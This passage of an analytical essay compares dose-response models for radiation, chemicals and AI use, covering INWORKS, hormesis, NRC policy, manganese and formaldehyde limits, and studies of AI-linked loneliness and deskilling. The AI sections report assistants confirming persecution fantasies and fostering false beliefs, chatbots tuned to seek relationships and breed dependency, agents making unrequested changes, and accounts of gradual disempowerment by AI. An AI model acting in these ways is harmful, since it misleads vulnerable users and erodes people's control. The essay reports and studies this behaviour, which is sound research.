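| Up to 200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| Up to 100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| Up to 50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| Up to 20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

This is the opposite of what a threshold would produce, and it also counts against a large DDREF. An earlier analysis found a slope of 0.32 per sievert for male survivors who were between 20 and 60 when the bombs fell. A DDREF of 2 would halve that to 0.16, which is below the whole INWORKS interval. The cardiology review *Updated Estimates of Radiation Risk for Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease* treats the correction as refuted. That is probably too strong, since the survivor estimate has an interval from 0.01 to 0.50 and a small correction would still fit.

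The steep slopes at low doses need careful interpretation, partly because INWORKS has no individual data on smoking. Richardson and colleagues checked for its influence indirectly by leaving out lung cancer, which lowered the slope only to 0.46. They also found little relation between dose and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause. These checks are reassuring about the overall result, but less so about the lowest doses. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018), an analysis of 167,003 British workers, found a statistically significant slope of 1.42 per sievert below 100 mSv. When the researchers excluded cancers of the lung and its lining, the excess was significant only over the full range of doses. British workers make up almost half of INWORKS,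 so the two studies are not independent.

The INWORKS slope was also oddly lower among people who started work before 1958 (0.20 per gray) than among later recruits (1.22). Early badges were less accurate, which may explain part of the gap, but a sixfold difference seems large for that. Another possible distortion is that healthier workers stay in their jobs longer and so receive higher doses, which would flatten the curve at high doses. Haylock and colleagues consider this explanation, but adjusting for length of employment changed their results little.

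INWORKS makes a threshold as high as 100 mGy look unlikely. It provides much less evidence about doses of 5 or 10 mGy, where the confidence interval includes both no effect and an effect several times larger than LNT predicts.

### Why small doses defeat epidemiology

Suppose that researchers follow two groups of $n$ people until everyone has died. One group has received an extra dose $D$ and the other has not. If $p$ is the usual probability of dying from solid cancer, LNT predicts $np\beta D$ extra deaths in the first group. Chance alone makes the difference between the groups vary with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2np(1-p)}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test, the predicted excess has to be about 2.5 standard deviations:

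$$np\beta D \ge 2.5\sqrt{2np(1-p)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{12.5\,(1-p)}{p\,\beta^2 D^2}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$ per gray, this gives $n \ge 200/D^2$. The study needs about 200 people per group at 1 gray, 20,000 at 100 mGy, 2 million at 10 mGy, and 200 million at 1 mGy. Each tenfold reduction in dose requires a hundred times as many people, because the predicted excess grows with $n$ but chance variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$.

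Real studies are more efficient than this because they compare many dose levels, but their estimates also become less precise at lower doses. In INWORKS, the confidence interval for doses up to 20 mGy is four times as wide as the one for doses up to 100 mGy.

Even an unlimited sample would not correct for other differences between people with higher and lower doses. At 10 mGy, LNT predicts a 0.5% rise in cancer deaths, and a difference that size could easily arise if the people with higher doses smoke slightly more or see doctors slightly less. Errors in the records can also affect the result. An earlier study of 407,391 nuclear workers in 15 countries found a significant excess of 0.97 per sievert. According to *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea*, the result stopped being significant when researchers removed the Canadian workers, whose dose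 measurements were uncertain.

Tondel, Nordquist and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden*, studied even lower doses, nearly all below 13 mGy, from Chernobyl fallout in Sweden. Among women the slope was 0.32 per gray, close to the survivors', with an interval that included zero. Among men it was 14 per gray, about 44 times the latest estimate for male survivors below 100 mGy. Such a gap between the sexes is hard to explain biologically. Some other difference between more and less contaminated places seems a likelier cause, and Tondel and colleagues say they cannot exclude one. They expect that epidemiology will never settle the shape of the curve at extremely low doses.

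### Thresholds and hormesis

If counting cancers cannot settle whether radiation has a threshold for causing cancer, biology might. In the first half of the twentieth century, scientists commonly assumed that all radiation damage had a threshold. *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* (Wojcik and Zölzer, 2024) says they gave up that assumption for cancer as they learned more about how radiation causes it. Critics of the model want to restore the threshold, and some believe that low doses are good for people, an effect called hormesis.

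In *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis*, Shibamoto and Nakamura (2018) set out the case that low doses of radiation can be beneficial. Their main evidence is the adaptive response, in which a small dose makes cells more resistant to a larger one that follows. Low doses can increase the production of DNA repair enzymes and antioxidants, which also protect against damage from other causes. If this added protection prevents as much harm as the radiation causes, there is no net effect and the dose-response curve has a threshold, and if it prevents more, the low dose is beneficial overall. One review they cite covered 54 measurements from 18 studies and found protection in most cases below 400 mGy.

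This mechanism is reasonable, and most biologists seem to accept that adaptive responses exist, but the responses do not appear reliably. Shibamoto and Nakamura's own group tested three strains of mice and found the response in only one. In another experiment, mice that received 70 or 140 mGy a year lived longer than unirradiated mice. When the same researchers repeated it, the unirradiated mice lived longer than those in the first experiment had, and the difference disappeared. This suggests that living conditions in the first experiment were poor and that radiation may have helped some of the mice survive infections.

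Studies of CT scans in mice have produced conflicting results. In one experiment, mice that had also received a tobacco carcinogen developed about twice as many tumours after repeated low doses of radiation. In another, cancer-prone mice lived longer after a single scan. Shibamoto and Nakamura give more weight to the second experiment because it used at least 100 mice per group instead of 20. That is fair, but both experiments used unusual animals, and neither closely matches the situation of a healthy worker who receives small doses for decades.

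The adaptive response also tends to be temporary (Jafarian-Dehkordi and Hoeschen, 2025, *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine*). Protection that fades within weeks may do little for someone whose cancer develops over twenty years. The same paper cites a 2018 review of the main low-dose studies in people, which rated 38% of the studies as giving strong or moderate support to LNT, 31% as giving weak to moderate support, 17% as giving none and 14% as inconclusive. The human evidence therefore leans towards LNT but isn't decisive.

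### The regulator's answer

In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to stop using LNT. The petitioners relied heavily on hormesis. Among other things, they wanted to double the yearly limit for workers to 100 mSv, give the public the same limit, and end the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC refused in 2021. It found "no compelling evidence" that hormesis was a valid basis for protection rules, and noted that no authoritative national or international advisory body supported using it that way.

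President Trump reopened the question in May 2025 with an executive order telling NRC to reconsider LNT. The order stated that the model and the rules built on it "lack sound scientific basis" (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). In July 2026, NRC proposed a rule that keeps LNT. It acknowledged that DNA repair and adaptive responses complicate the linear model and that low doses might have no effect, but it found no alternative that scientists agree on and is ready for regulatory use.

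NRC also considered setting a cancer limit at a threshold, as it does for skin burns, but decided that the evidence did not support this. A threshold would require DNA repair to work perfectly at low doses, and while the body's defences against tumours are efficient, cells can get past them. NRC also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. A threshold that low would not justify raising the American limit of 50 mSv a year.

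It would still matter whether such a threshold applied to a year or to a lifetime. A radiographer who receives 0.38 mSv a year never comes near 10 mSv in a single year, but passes a total of 10 mSv after 27 years of work. If the body repaired damage within days, the threshold would apply to short periods, and a career total would be the wrong thing to measure.

NRC nevertheless says that LNT can lead to overly conservative protection at very low doses. The same proposal would drop ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. "Conservative" is a reasonable description if the risk near zero is smaller than the line predicts, but the INWORKS results show no sign of that, since the slopes get steeper at low doses. NRC has a better argument about cost: a risk too small to detect may not be worth a lot of money to reduce, whichever curve is right.

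### Reference doses for chemicals

For most harms other than cancer, toxicologists assume there is a threshold, because the body can break down, excrete or compensate for small amounts of many substances. They try to find a dose safely below that threshold.

The traditional method uses the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in a study at which researchers found no significant harm. Its weakness is that poor studies detect less harm, so a smaller study tends to produce a higher "safe" dose. Suppose that no animal in the untreated group falls ill. With ten animals per group, three sick animals at a given dose are not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.105), so that dose could count as a NOAEL even though it made 30% of the animals ill. With 50 animals per group, five sick animals are significant (p = 0.028), so illness in 10% of the animals would rule the dose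 out.

The benchmark dose corrects this. Toxicologists fit a curve to all the data and find the dose at which harm rises by a set amount, often 10%. They then use the lower end of that dose's confidence interval, so a small study leads to a lower, more cautious figure.

Whichever starting point they choose, they divide it by uncertainty factors, usually of up to 10 each. One factor allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. There may be further factors if the study was short, if important kinds of harm remain untested, or if even the lowest dose did harm. The result is

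$$\text{reference dose} = \frac{\text{starting point}}{UF_1 \times UF_2 \times \dots},$$

a daily dose that is probably harmless over a lifetime. For substances in air, the equivalent is a reference concentration.

Manganese shows how much the method matters. In 1992 Roels and colleagues compared 92 workers who breathed manganese dust at a Belgian battery factory with 101 other workers. The exposed workers did worse on tests of skills such as eye-hand coordination. Two American agencies used this study to set a safe level for the general public.

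EPA started from the lowest level with an observed effect, 150 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), because the study had no NOAEL. Workers breathe about half of their daily air at work, on five days out of seven, so the equivalent for continuous exposure is

$$150 \times \tfrac{10}{20} \times \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 54\ \text{µg/m}^3.$$

EPA rounded this to 50 µg/m³ and divided by 1,000 to get 0.05 µg/m³. The divisor combined a factor of 10 for sensitive people, another 10 for the missing NOAEL, and a third 10 for gaps in the data.

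The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry fitted a curve instead. Its benchmark was 142 µg/m³, which it adjusted for hours of exposure:

$$142 \times \tfrac{8}{24} \times \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 34\ \text{µg/m}^3.$$

It didn't need an uncertainty factor for a missing NOAEL, so it divided by only 100 and arrived at 0.3 µg/m³, six times EPA's figure. Neither agency had found the threshold, so both numbers are cautious guesses about where it might be.

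A reference concentration also gives no probability of harm. It shows that someone who breathes three times that level is outside the presumed safe zone, but not how likely they are to fall ill. A linear model gives a probability. For ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, EPA's estimates imply that a lifetime at 11 parts per trillion carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) measured an average of 172 parts per trillion over five days at a residential site in Port Neches, Texas. If that were the lifetime average, the risk would be $172/11 \approx 16$ in 10,000. Five days of measurements can't establish a lifetime average, but the calculation shows how serious the risk would be if that level persisted.

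### Formaldehyde

EPA is now proposing to move formaldehyde, a well-known carcinogen, from the linear approach to the threshold approach. Formaldehyde is present in composite wood and many other products, and it also irritates the eyes and nose. EPA's final risk evaluation of December 2024 drew on an estimate of cancer risk per unit of concentration that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had reviewed.

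A year later, EPA's *Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) used a different starting point, 0.3 parts per million, based on sensory irritation. It applied an uncertainty factor of 1, which leaves no margin between the starting point and the level EPA treats as safe. AIHA, an association of industrial hygienists, explains in *EPA Proposes Threshold for Formaldehyde Risk* (2025) that some uses would no longer count as an unreasonable risk to workers. EPA still holds that formaldehyde as a whole poses an unreasonable risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Formaldehyde Would Be Less Risky for Some Workers Under EPA Plan* (2025).

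The switch makes sense if formaldehyde causes cancer only at concentrations that first irritate and injure the lining of the nose, because preventing the irritation would then prevent the cancer. If formaldehyde can also damage DNA without causing irritation, some risk would remain below 0.3 parts per million, and the new method would count it as zero. UCSF PRHE's *EPA’s proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025) objects that EPA would be abandoning its peer-reviewed cancer estimate for an approach that the chemical industry prefers. An industry's preference doesn't make a method wrong, but a factor of 1 is hard to defend when people's sensitivity varies.

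The change is not final. In September 2026, EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* page still listed the draft memorandum as the latest step.

### How a population can lose its threshold

A population may have no threshold even if every individual in it does. Crump and colleagues made the basic argument for cancer in 1976. Most diseases have causes other than the chemical in question, and these will already have brought some people just short of their threshold. If the chemical adds to the same process, a tiny dose is enough to push those people over it. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the US National Research Council extended this reasoning to other diseases, adding that people differ in sensitivity. It recommended that regulators estimate risks at low doses for these diseases too.

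Suppose that everyone falls ill when the total burden on their kidneys passes 100 units. Age, infections and diet already impose a burden that varies from person to person, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 (a normal distribution). About 2.3% of people are then ill before any exposure. If a chemical adds $d$ units to everyone's burden, the share who are ill becomes

$$P(d) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{100 - 60 - d}{20}\right),$$

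where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small $d$ this rises almost in a straight line.

In a hypothetical population with no background burden, people differ only in sensitivity. Their thresholds for illness follow a lognormal distribution, with half at or below 100 units and about two-thirds between 50 and 200. The table compares the extra cases per million people.

| Added dose (units) | With a background burden | With varied sensitivity only |
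|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 270 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,840 | 0 |
| 10 | 44,060 | 450 |

With a background burden, a dose of 0.1 causes about a tenth as many cases as a dose of 1, even though every person in the example has a sharp threshold. If people varied in sensitivity but had no background burden, the risk would fall to zero long before the dose did.

Rhomberg and colleagues made this objection in 2011, in a paper whose title calls linear extrapolation for noncancer effects "the exception, not the rule". They argued that differences in sensitivity widen the range of doses over which people fall ill but do not make the dose-response curve straight. They accepted that adding to a background process can make the curve straight, but only if the chemical acts through the same mechanism as the existing disease, which they thought unusual outside cancer. They attributed the straight lines found in studies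 of human populations to errors in estimating exposure, which put some people who were above the threshold in the low-dose group and so hide a real threshold.

The objections seem right within their scope, and the argument remains strongest for radiation and cancer. Cancer is common without added radiation, and radiation damages DNA, as many other causes of cancer do. NRC's proposal quotes a staff judgment that there is no reason to believe the body's defences act differently on spontaneous and radiation-induced tumours. For manganese or formaldehyde, someone would have to show that the chemical adds to a process already under way.

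### What is known and what is assumed

The linear no-threshold (LNT) model is partly a finding and partly a policy. The finding is that cancer rates rise roughly in proportion to dose among people who received around 100 mGy or more, and probably at somewhat lower doses too. New data could overturn this finding. ICRP says that epidemiology gives the model "considerable, although not decisive, support".

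For doses of a few millisieverts, LNT is a policy choice. NRC said in 1991 that whether such doses cause cancer was "not firmly established", and it adopted LNT because it lacked convincing evidence of a threshold. Someone could accept every result from INWORKS and still reject that choice, because it also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction. If there is a threshold, LNT wastes money on protection. If the true curve is steeper near zero, as the INWORKS estimates weakly suggest, LNT leaves people with more risk than regulators intended, so it is not the most cautious policy available. A policy assumption also doesn't justify forecasts of actual deaths, for example by multiplying a minute risk by the millions of people who share a collective dose.

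Assuming that harm rises in a straight line with dose is convenient when nobody knows the true curve, but the line still needs a slope. Radiation scientists could calculate one only because they had decades of death records for people who had received large, known doses. An operator could likewise decide, as a policy, to treat the harm from an AI system as proportional to its use. To set a budget on that basis, the operator would first need cases in which heavy use did measurable harm.

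## What is known about how AI harms grow with use

To show that heavy use of AI does measurable harm, studies have to compare people who use it a little with people who use it a lot. Several such studies exist, most from the past two years. Their results are much harder to interpret when participants chose how much to use AI than when researchers assigned the amount, because lonely or struggling people may use it more to begin with.

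### What exposure to AI consists of

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, propose to study AI the way epidemiologists study air pollution. They distinguish between ambient exposure, which comes from systems people do not choose to use, and personal exposure, which comes from using a chatbot or similar tool directly. Ambient exposure can affect someone who has never opened ChatGPT, for example when an algorithm ranks the news they read or decides how long they wait in an emergency department.

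In this scheme, personal exposure has five dimensions: access to the technology, the tools a person uses, intensity (how often and how long), purpose, and dependency. Only intensity resembles a dose. If two people each use the same assistant for an hour a day, one to fix code and the other to ask whether to leave a marriage, there is little reason to expect the same effect on both. Nobody has weights for purpose or dependency comparable to those the ICRP uses for radiation.

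Parikh and colleagues also warn that the dose-response curve may not rise steadily, because AI can help people too, so moderate use might be good for someone and extreme use bad. Suppose that the first 30 minutes of use each day give a person 5 points of benefit, spread evenly, and later minutes give none, while every ten minutes of use does 1 point of harm. The net effect is +2 at 30 minutes, zero at 50 and −3 at 80. Harm is proportional to use in this example, yet researchers would conclude that AI helps if they studied light users and that it hurts if they studied heavy users.

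It is unknown how AI harms grow with use. According to Parikh and colleagues, no nationally representative survey links AI use to health, and most experiments measure the effect of one task over a short time. They compare this to studying diet by measuring a single meal.

### Loneliness and time of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people than those who had spent less, even after adjustment for their starting levels.

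Participants chose how long to talk, so this apparent dose-response curve may not show the effect of use. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from 1 to 28. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start does not rule this out. The assigned voices did change the time people spent, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the more expressive voice. But a voice also changes the conversation, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of time spent. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

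A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later, but people who were still heavily engaged then had lower well-being. Less time with other people in person explained most of this link. The second survey measured current use, in-person contact and well-being at the same time, so it too cannot show which came first. An earlier survey of companion users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found no significant direct relation between session length and loneliness.

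The best causal evidence comes from taking AI away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, a small effect. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person, but mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

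Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so loneliness can apparently grow even when people don't treat the assistant as a friend. In 7.7% of their written answers, people who had given up ChatGPT for two weeks said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, and asking for help also gives people a chance for a little company.

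Participants were randomly assigned to abstain for one day or fourteen, so the result is good evidence that AI use was causing some of the loneliness in this group. However, participants knew what they had been asked to do, and some may have gone out more because they expected to benefit. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and these people may be the most attached to it. Two weeks after the trial, the difference had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, but by then 24% of the fourteen-day group and 34% of the one-day group had dropped out.

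The trial provides much less evidence about the shape of the curve, because it had only two groups and curves of any shape can pass through two points. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the benefit of stopping depended on earlier use. It was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but was unrelated to how many minutes they usually spent each day. Both should matter if loneliness builds up in proportion to total hours, which are daily minutes multiplied by days of use. The result is only a hint that minutes may be the wrong thing to count, because the minutes were self-reported and people who adopted ChatGPT early may differ from others in many ways. A third group abstaining for a week would help, but if its effect were half as large, detecting it equally well would take four times as many people per group.

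### A dose of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned several doses and obtained a dose-response curve. The dose was the strength of the model's relationship-seeking behavior toward the user. They varied it by adding a pattern, scaled by a number $\lambda$, to the model's internal activity. The model was cold and formal at $\lambda = -1$, while at $\lambda = 1$ it was extremely warm, showed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

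The warm versions made people more attached than the cold ones did, and sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. But attachment peaked at $\lambda = 0.5$ and was lower at $\lambda = 1$, perhaps because people disliked that much warmth from a machine. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a $\lambda$ of about 0.3, not far from the peak.

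Toxicologists often test high doses and estimate the effects of lower ones from the results. That method would fail here, because a straight line from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 1$ underestimates attachment at intermediate values. A developer who tested only the warmest version and found the attachment acceptable would have missed the version that users became most attached to.

Attachment is not necessarily harmful, though. After four weeks, people who talked to warm and cold versions of the model showed no detectable difference in emotional or social health, and the confidence intervals allow only small effects. Kirk and colleagues did find a possible early sign of dependency in 23% of participants, who grew more distressed at parting from the model while liking it less. This pattern is not enough to diagnose dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold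 one, about one more showed it.

None of this measures the effect of using AI more, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the daily group or to the comparison group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation. Daily users were twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to the model at the end, which fits with growing attachment but does not prove that repetition caused it.

### Doctors who use AI and then work without it

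People may lose a skill if they stop practising it because AI does the work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, it compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused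 the drop in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

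| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they were using AI was statistically significant. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting level.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they performed the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once doctors work alone again. This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial is too small to settle it. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI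 held up. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal", although doctors tend to improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

Hospitals or researchers decided when to introduce AI in the Polish and Norwegian studies, so the doctors' enthusiasm for AI explains less of the result than it would in a survey. But neither study assigned different amounts of AI use, so they cannot show whether fifty assisted procedures do less damage than five hundred, or whether the damage depends on how many procedures a doctor still performs without AI.

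### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Trials of a few thousand people will miss rare harms. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for any that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

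About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to foster false beliefs, for example when an assistant confirmed a persecution fantasy. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The rate was generally higher when users seemed more dependent, attached or vulnerable.

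That last pattern resembles a dose-response curve, but dependence is different from amount of use, and the researchers rated it from the same conversation in which they looked for harm. For privacy reasons they examined each conversation separately, so they could not add up one person's exposure. Someone who has ten conversations a day would encounter nearly three severe cases of potential false belief a year if the cases were spread evenly. But they are almost certainly spread unevenly, and a programmer may encounter none while a person in crisis may encounter dozens.

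Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated disempowerment compounds, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs. The argument is reasonable, but researchers cannot test it with single transcripts. A transcript can show how one conversation develops, and in most of the groups of similar conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined for false beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

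### Tipping points and gradual disempowerment

Some accounts of AI's effects on society predict harm that is not proportional to use. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes and criticizes two of them.

In Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk (2025), harms that a society could survive individually, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of rights, together wear down its ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, which needs no such shock. As AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, those systems depend less on people, who then have less power to keep the systems serving human interests or to resist losing more influence.

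A toy model shows how a tipping point can arise. Let $x$ be the damage to an institution and $u$ the new damage that AI use causes each month. Staff repair more when there is more to repair, but damage also erodes the expertise they need for repairs:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u - 0.2x\left(1 - \frac{x}{100}\right).$$

Repair peaks at 5 units a month, when $x = 50$. Starting from no damage, damage levels off at 28 units if $u$ is 4 and at 43 if $u$ is 4.9. If $u$ is 5.1, damage never stops growing. At $x = 50$ it grows by only 0.1 units a month, so the institution looks almost stable even though it will eventually collapse.

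A cap on total new damage would not prevent this, because the speed at which damage arrives also matters. At 4 units a month, 400 units of new damage arrive over 100 months and leave the institution with a steady 28 units of damage. At 5.1 a month, the same 400 units arrive in 78 months and leave it with 48 units, a number that is still rising. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise recommends traditional risk management when harm follows a linear path, and methods that analyse the whole system when feedback and cascades are important.

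Jedlička mainly objects that both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People notice what a technology is doing to them and organize against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, which makes a smooth decline everywhere at once less likely. Jedlička expects conflict and reversals instead.

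In the toy model, resistance can prevent collapse. If people cut their use by 0.5% for each unit of damage, a starting rate of 5.1 leads to a stable level of 31. But this works only if people recognize the damage early and still have the means to act. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people will, and according to Jedlička they expect AI-enhanced security forces to suppress any revolt. Sharma and colleagues give another reason for doubt, since they found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. Jedlička also acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that a long, gradual decline remains possible.

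The criticism is convincing against any forecast of a smooth, unopposed slide, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Neither side has the measurements needed to estimate whether there is a tipping point or where it lies.

### Benefits at the same dose, and models that change

Manganese dust has no benefit for welders, so a regulator can study its harm separately and weigh the cost of ventilation afterwards. With AI, the same conversation may both help and harm a person, sometimes in the same respect. In a week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants were less lonely after each daily session, although loneliness also fell in the control group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion did better than students without one. It also cites a study in which daily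 texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen student did.

These results are consistent with the finding that people felt less lonely after giving AI up. A chat may relieve loneliness that evening but replace a phone call that would have strengthened a friendship. A study that measures loneliness right after the chat captures the relief, while one that measures it after two weeks captures the net effect. Results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with, since it can help more than having no one to talk to but less than talking to a friend.

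AI systems also change faster than researchers can study them. Data on people exposed to radiation in 1945 are still useful because gamma rays affect the body in the same way today. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with very different models. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, so an hour with a chatbot in 2025 was a different exposure from an hour in 2023.

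Changes in models or users over time can also look like a dose effect. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, and users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

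Parikh and colleagues point out two more problems. A chatbot adapts to each user, so two people who use it for the same number of hours do not receive the same exposure. One person's use can also change what others see, for instance through the algorithms that select their news, so a group that avoids chatbots can still be partly exposed.

### Which curve to assume

A reasonable assumption is that harm from unrequested changes by AI agents is proportional to use. Doubling the number of runs on similar tasks should roughly double the number of runs with such changes. The assumption fails when many agents react to the same event, as the simulated purchasing agents did. The rate must also be re-estimated whenever the model changes.

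For loneliness, an operator may assume as a policy that harm rises with long-term use, but the evidence does not support counting a fixed amount of harm per minute. For skills, it seems better to track how much people still practice without AI than how much they use it. For attachment, developers cannot safely assume that harm always rises with the dose, at least when the dose is the model's warmth, so they should test moderate versions as well as extreme ones. For delusions and similar crises, an average curve is of little use because the risk depends so heavily on the person.

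Limits that are too strict deprive people of the benefits of AI. If a hospital withheld the software from less experienced doctors to protect their skills, and the Norwegian rates held, those doctors would miss polyps in about 76 of every 1,000 patients in whom a doctor using AI would have found one. That is a lot of harm to accept to prevent a loss of skill that may be temporary. A limit on the use of AI companions might likewise do the most harm to people who have nobody else to talk to at night.

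A limit that is too lax may go unnoticed. A rise in loneliness of a tenth of a standard deviation is too small for most people to notice in their own lives, let alone blame on an assistant. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so even an effect of that size could matter if it is common among them. An operator who assumed that moderate use was below the threshold for harm would record this harm as zero.

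Assuming that harm to institutions grows in proportion to AI use is the lax choice, because if there is a tipping point, a line fitted to the early, mild damage will predict more mild damage right up to the collapse. Slower adoption would give people time to see whether damage levels off, but it would also delay whatever good the technology does. An operator can relax a limit that proves too strict, but may not be able to rebuild an institution whose experts have left.

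## Averages, short-term limits and ceilings

Every limit on accumulated exposure needs a period over which to add the exposure up. A welder can take in the same total amount of manganese by breathing a little all day or a lot in fifteen minutes. A limit on the day's total is enough if both patterns do equal harm, but it will allow some dangerous days if the short exposure does more.

### Haber's rule

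In 1924 the German chemist Fritz Haber described experiments in which cats breathed phosgene, a war gas. The harm seemed to depend only on the concentration $C$ multiplied by the duration $t$:

$$C \times t = k,$$

where $k$ is a constant for a given effect. By this rule, 10 minutes at 60 parts per million (ppm) do the same damage as an hour at 10 ppm. The idea is older than Haber. Rozman and Doull trace it to Warren, who studied how salt poisons water fleas, and they write that most later attempts to explore it "ended in frustration" because of deviations from the rule. Haber did not expect it to hold for every poison either.

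Even phosgene follows Haber's rule only some of the time. The rule fits the loss of lung function after single exposures of 5 minutes to 8 hours, but when exposures continue over weeks, concentration matters more than the product of concentration and time. In rats, the rule fails even within a single session for trichloroethylene, a solvent that slows reactions. Shorter exposures need a higher concentration to have the same effect, but the increase is smaller than the rule predicts. Using the rule to derive a limit for short exposures from a study of long ones would therefore set the limit too high.

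In 1986 ten Berge and colleagues added an exponent:

$$C^n \times t = k.$$

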